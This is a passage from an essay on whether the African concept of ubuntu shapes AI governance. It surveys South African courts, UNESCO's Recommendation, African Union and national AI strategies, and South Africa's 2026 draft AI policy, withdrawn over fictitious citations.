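Judges have also been cautious in contract law. In a 2011 dispute over a supermarket lease, the Constitutional Court suggested that ubuntu might support a duty to negotiate in good faith, but did not decide the point because the tenant had raised it too late. In *Beadica* (2020), several small businesses lost their premises after giving late notice that they wanted to renew their leases. The majority accepted that ubuntu informs public policy, but held that judges may not refuse to enforce a contract merely because they think it unfair. The unfairness must be serious enough to make enforcement contrary to public policy.

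If the speech company refused to renegotiate its contract with the 40,000 speakers, the speakers could cite these cases, but they might still lose. They could not sue for a breach of ubuntu alone. They would need a recognised claim, such as one in contract or privacy, and could then ask the court to interpret it in light of ubuntu.

Parliament has gone further in child justice. The Child Justice Act of 2008 lists promoting "the spirit of ubuntu" among its aims and connects this to reconciliation and the involvement of parents, victims and communities. It also provides ways to pursue this aim, such as diverting a child from trial to a meeting with the victim and both families. Officials don't need a theory of ubuntu to apply the Act, because it specifies whom to invite and what an agreement may contain.

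South Africa's main data law, the Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013, is based on individual privacy and doesn't mention ubuntu. Unusually, it also protects information about organisations with legal personality. If the speakers' council registered as a cooperative, the Act would cover information about the cooperative itself. But the Act would not let the council control what a model infers about the speakers, so it falls short of group privacy.

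### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The Recommendation does not legally bind governments, but Yilma reports that 46 African states have endorsed it.

One of the four values in UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". The Recommendation states that "every human belongs to a greater whole" and calls for an "uncalculated bond of solidarity". It doesn't name ubuntu, but Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African philosopher in the group that drafted it, says the group added the passage to incorporate ubuntu as well as Buddhism and Taoism. Six of the group's 24 members were African.

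The passage also says that AI systems should not turn people against each other or undermine their freedom to make their own decisions. The first requirement could support a duty that an ethics of separate individuals might overlook. If a recommender system increased its audience by spreading insults between two ethnic groups, a regulator could object to the damage to the groups' relationship without finding any one post unlawful. Under the Recommendation, governments should assess the ethical impact of AI systems, which gives them a procedure for raising the objection. But it doesn't explain how to recognise such damage, and Yilma fairly criticises it for leaving interconnectedness so abstract.

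In *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective* (2023), Dorine van Norren reviewed the study that UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science had written before the drafting began. In her view, the study's starting points, such as individual human rights, don't fully fit an ethic that includes past and future generations. She argues that ubuntu favours openness within a group over individual privacy but also calls for stronger protection of the group's privacy.

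UNESCO's final text describes privacy as essential to human dignity, autonomy and agency, and does not adopt van Norren's idea of it. The fishing village that lost jobs over anonymous HIV figures could appeal to the value of solidarity, but the privacy section would offer it little. Leaving out van Norren's version was probably wise in one respect, because openness within the group could expose the mother in KwaZulu-Natal to her relatives. But UNESCO could have protected the village from outsiders without adopting that openness.

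### The African Commission and the African Union

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors compliance with the African Charter, named ubuntu in its Resolution 473 of 2021. The preamble includes it in the list of African values that Yilma criticises as unclear, and a footnote defines it as "the shared humanity that connects all of us to each other".

In the operative part, the commission asks states to seriously consider African "values, norms and ethics" when they write rules for AI. A government could comply by considering ubuntu and rejecting it. The commission made a firmer commitment itself, to set up an expert body to study AI and eventually to develop guidelines.

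It held a workshop on a draft of the study in May 2024, consulted on it that autumn, and published it in April 2025 with about a month for comments. The draft is mostly descriptive and has only a few pages on ethics. It names ubuntu as a framework that combines interconnectedness, solidarity, communality and respect, and says the first step is to identify which values AI systems should embody. Yilma points out that it leaves this step to African states and "stakeholders". If "stakeholders" means African companies, the draft also omits the foreign firms that critics most often accuse of ignoring African values. The draft therefore leaves to others much of what the resolution had suggested the study might do.

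The commission has a stronger basis for communal claims than ubuntu, because the African Charter's rights of peoples are binding. In a decision made public in 2010, the commission used them to find that Kenya had violated the rights of the Endorois, a herding people it had removed from their land to make a wildlife reserve. The commission said that Kenya should have consulted them effectively and given them a share of the benefits. If a government licensed recordings of a small language without asking its speakers, they might try a similar argument. They would have to show that they were a people and that the Charter's rights to culture or development covered the recordings, which is uncertain.

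The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which foreign ministers adopted in July 2024, calls for ethical guidelines that respect "values such as Ubuntu, which respects collective community over individuality". Yilma objects that to "respect" a value usually means not to interfere with it, and that the strategy therefore treats AI as a threat to African values instead of using those values to define AI ethics. The objection relies heavily on this meaning of "respect", but people can also respect elders by actively looking after them.

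The definition of ubuntu is a more serious problem. "Community over individuality" describes radical communitarianism, which Gyekye rejected, and it fits badly with Metz's emphasis on each individual's capacity for relationships. It also conflicts with how South African judges have used ubuntu. The African Union should correct the definition before anyone bases guidelines on it.

The African Union's development agency had published a more ambitious white paper earlier in 2024. Under the heading "defining African AI ethics", it proposed unified legal systems that would set out those ethics. It also urged states to adopt UNESCO's Recommendation into national law or policy, which Yilma thinks contradicts the first aim. The two are compatible if states treat UNESCO's text as a minimum and add to it. The strategy ministers adopted did not define African AI ethics.

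### Five national strategies

Yilma also examined the five African national strategies that were available in English at the time. None mentions ubuntu.

| Country and year | Approach to AI ethics | Link to ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| Mauritius, 2018 | Calls for a code of ethics but doesn't provide one | None |
| Egypt, 2019 | Leaves ethics to a 2023 charter, which interprets guidelines from UNESCO, the OECD and the European Union | None |
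| Ghana, 2022 | Plans to review and distribute guidelines, including those of the OECD and UNESCO | None |
| Benin, 2023 | Proposes a law requiring impact analyses and monitoring of AI systems | Similar values, according to Yilma |
| Rwanda, 2023 | Promises practical guidelines | None |

Benin's strategy says monitoring should ensure due consideration for a list of concepts including people, the planet, prosperity, peace and solidarity. Yilma sees an indirect reference to ubuntu here, noting that research has found related ideas in some of Benin's languages. A simpler explanation is that people, planet, prosperity and peace are four of the five themes of the United Nations' 2030 development goals. The rest of the list, from transparency to solidarity, closely follows the headings Jobin and colleagues used to sort the world's AI guidelines. Benin's officials may well have had local values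 in mind, but the wording is weak evidence that they did.

Even so, Benin's approach is more useful than simply praising ubuntu, because it ties its values to a proposed legal duty. If the law required an impact analysis that covered solidarity, someone would have to decide what to look for, such as whether a welfare system discouraged relatives from living together.

Yilma suggests several reasons why the other strategies omit ubuntu. It may not be prominent in Mauritius, and Egypt may not regard it as part of its own ethics. Government ministries led most of the drafting, and they were often more interested in economic growth than in philosophy. Ghana drew heavily on a 2021 blueprint from Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital development. That blueprint doesn't mention ubuntu either, although South Africa led the work on it.

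The sample is small. Algeria and Senegal had published strategies only in French, and several other governments had not made theirs public. The survey therefore shows that these five governments wrote their strategies without ubuntu, but not that African governments in general have rejected it.

### South Africa's draft AI policy of 2026

South Africa went further by naming ubuntu in a draft national policy. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published the 86-page *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) for comment on 10 April. It proposed seven new bodies, including a regulator, an ethics board and an ombudsperson.

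The draft discusses ubuntu in a part about promoting cultural and human values. One passage presents it as the basis for projects in which universities and start-ups would build products that reflect South African culture. The other, headed "Ubuntu as a beacon and a lens", describes it as a philosophy of "interdependence, community, and shared responsibility" that guides AI policy, and concludes that AI should serve the common good, respect diversity and promote everyone's well-being.

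No specific duty follows from either passage. Elsewhere, the draft lists six key principles of responsible AI: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Ubuntu is not among them. Microsoft publishes the same six principles in the same order for its own AI, although this doesn't prove that officials copied them.

The draft treats *Batho Pele* quite differently from ubuntu. The phrase is Sotho for "people first", and it has been the name of the South African government's policy on public services since 1997. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies wrote that AI in the public service "must exhibit the principles of Batho Pele". The eight principles include consultation, access, information and redress. If a welfare office used a chatbot that gave people no way to correct a mistake, an auditor could say which principle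 it had broken. The government had already written down what Batho Pele requires of officials, though as a philosophy it is no deeper than ubuntu.

The proposed institutions also owe little to ubuntu. The ombudsperson would let "affected individuals" challenge decisions made by AI. A farmer refused a loan could complain, but the draft doesn't say whether a community could complain about a model that profiled all its members. It does call for diverse communities to help design and deploy AI, but doesn't say what would happen if one objected.

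Directly after the passage on ubuntu, the draft proposes making it reasonably easy for AI developers to use material held by public broadcasters, without burdening the broadcasters. For a small language, decades of radio programmes could be the best training data. Some community data licences require developers to give something back to the speakers, but the draft does not. A policy guided by ubuntu could have made this a condition of access.

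Some of the draft's other proposals are more communal. The draft proposes rules on cross-border data transfers to prevent a repeat of colonial data extraction, equitable pay for South Africans who do AI work for foreign employers, and a human alternative for consumers where feasible. Ubuntu could support all three, but the draft doesn't derive any of them from it, and the rest of the text doesn't depend on the two passages about ubuntu.

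The draft also gave little attention to African philosophers. Its passages on ubuntu cite nobody, and none of its 67 references has the word in its title. Naming an African idea without engaging with the people who have worked on it is a poor remedy for epistemic injustice.

### The withdrawal and the redraft

The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April after the news site News24 found that some of the academic sources in its reference list were fictitious. He said the most plausible explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without checking them. He also said this proved the need for human oversight of AI, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reported that as many as six references were invented and that the department had suspended two officials while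 it investigated.

The cabinet approved the withdrawal in early June so that the department could rework the policy, as SAnews reported in *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). A notice in the Government Gazette of 12 June withdrew the draft "in its entirety". The passages on ubuntu therefore have no official standing. They would have had little legal force even if the policy had been adopted, since such a policy guides the government and usually needs legislation before it binds companies.

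The timetable has since slipped. In June, the department aimed to send a new draft to the cabinet by November and publish it for comment in January 2027. By September, Malatsi was promising the draft by March, according to *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026). The team had a 30 November deadline, according to *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026), but the draft was due to reach the cabinet only by March 2027, with public comment to follow. In late November, the officials rewriting the draft told members of parliament that they had no mandate to brief them, according to *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (TechCentral, 2026).

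The new policy may also take a different form. *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that the government plans to issue guidelines and let each sector write its own AI strategy. The guidelines could then include ubuntu while health, banking and police officials write strategies that ignore it. But a sector's strategy could also be more specific than a national policy. A health strategy, for instance, could require researchers to get a community's agreement before publishing predictions about it.

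The parliamentary committee has been considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act, which could create enforceable duties. It could require a government department to engage with a community before using AI to draw conclusions about its members, much as the Constitutional Court required Johannesburg to engage with people before evicting them. It could also let community organisations complain to an ombudsperson. Even if the Act never mentioned ubuntu, either provision would protect the 40,000 speakers more than another paragraph calling ubuntu a beacon.
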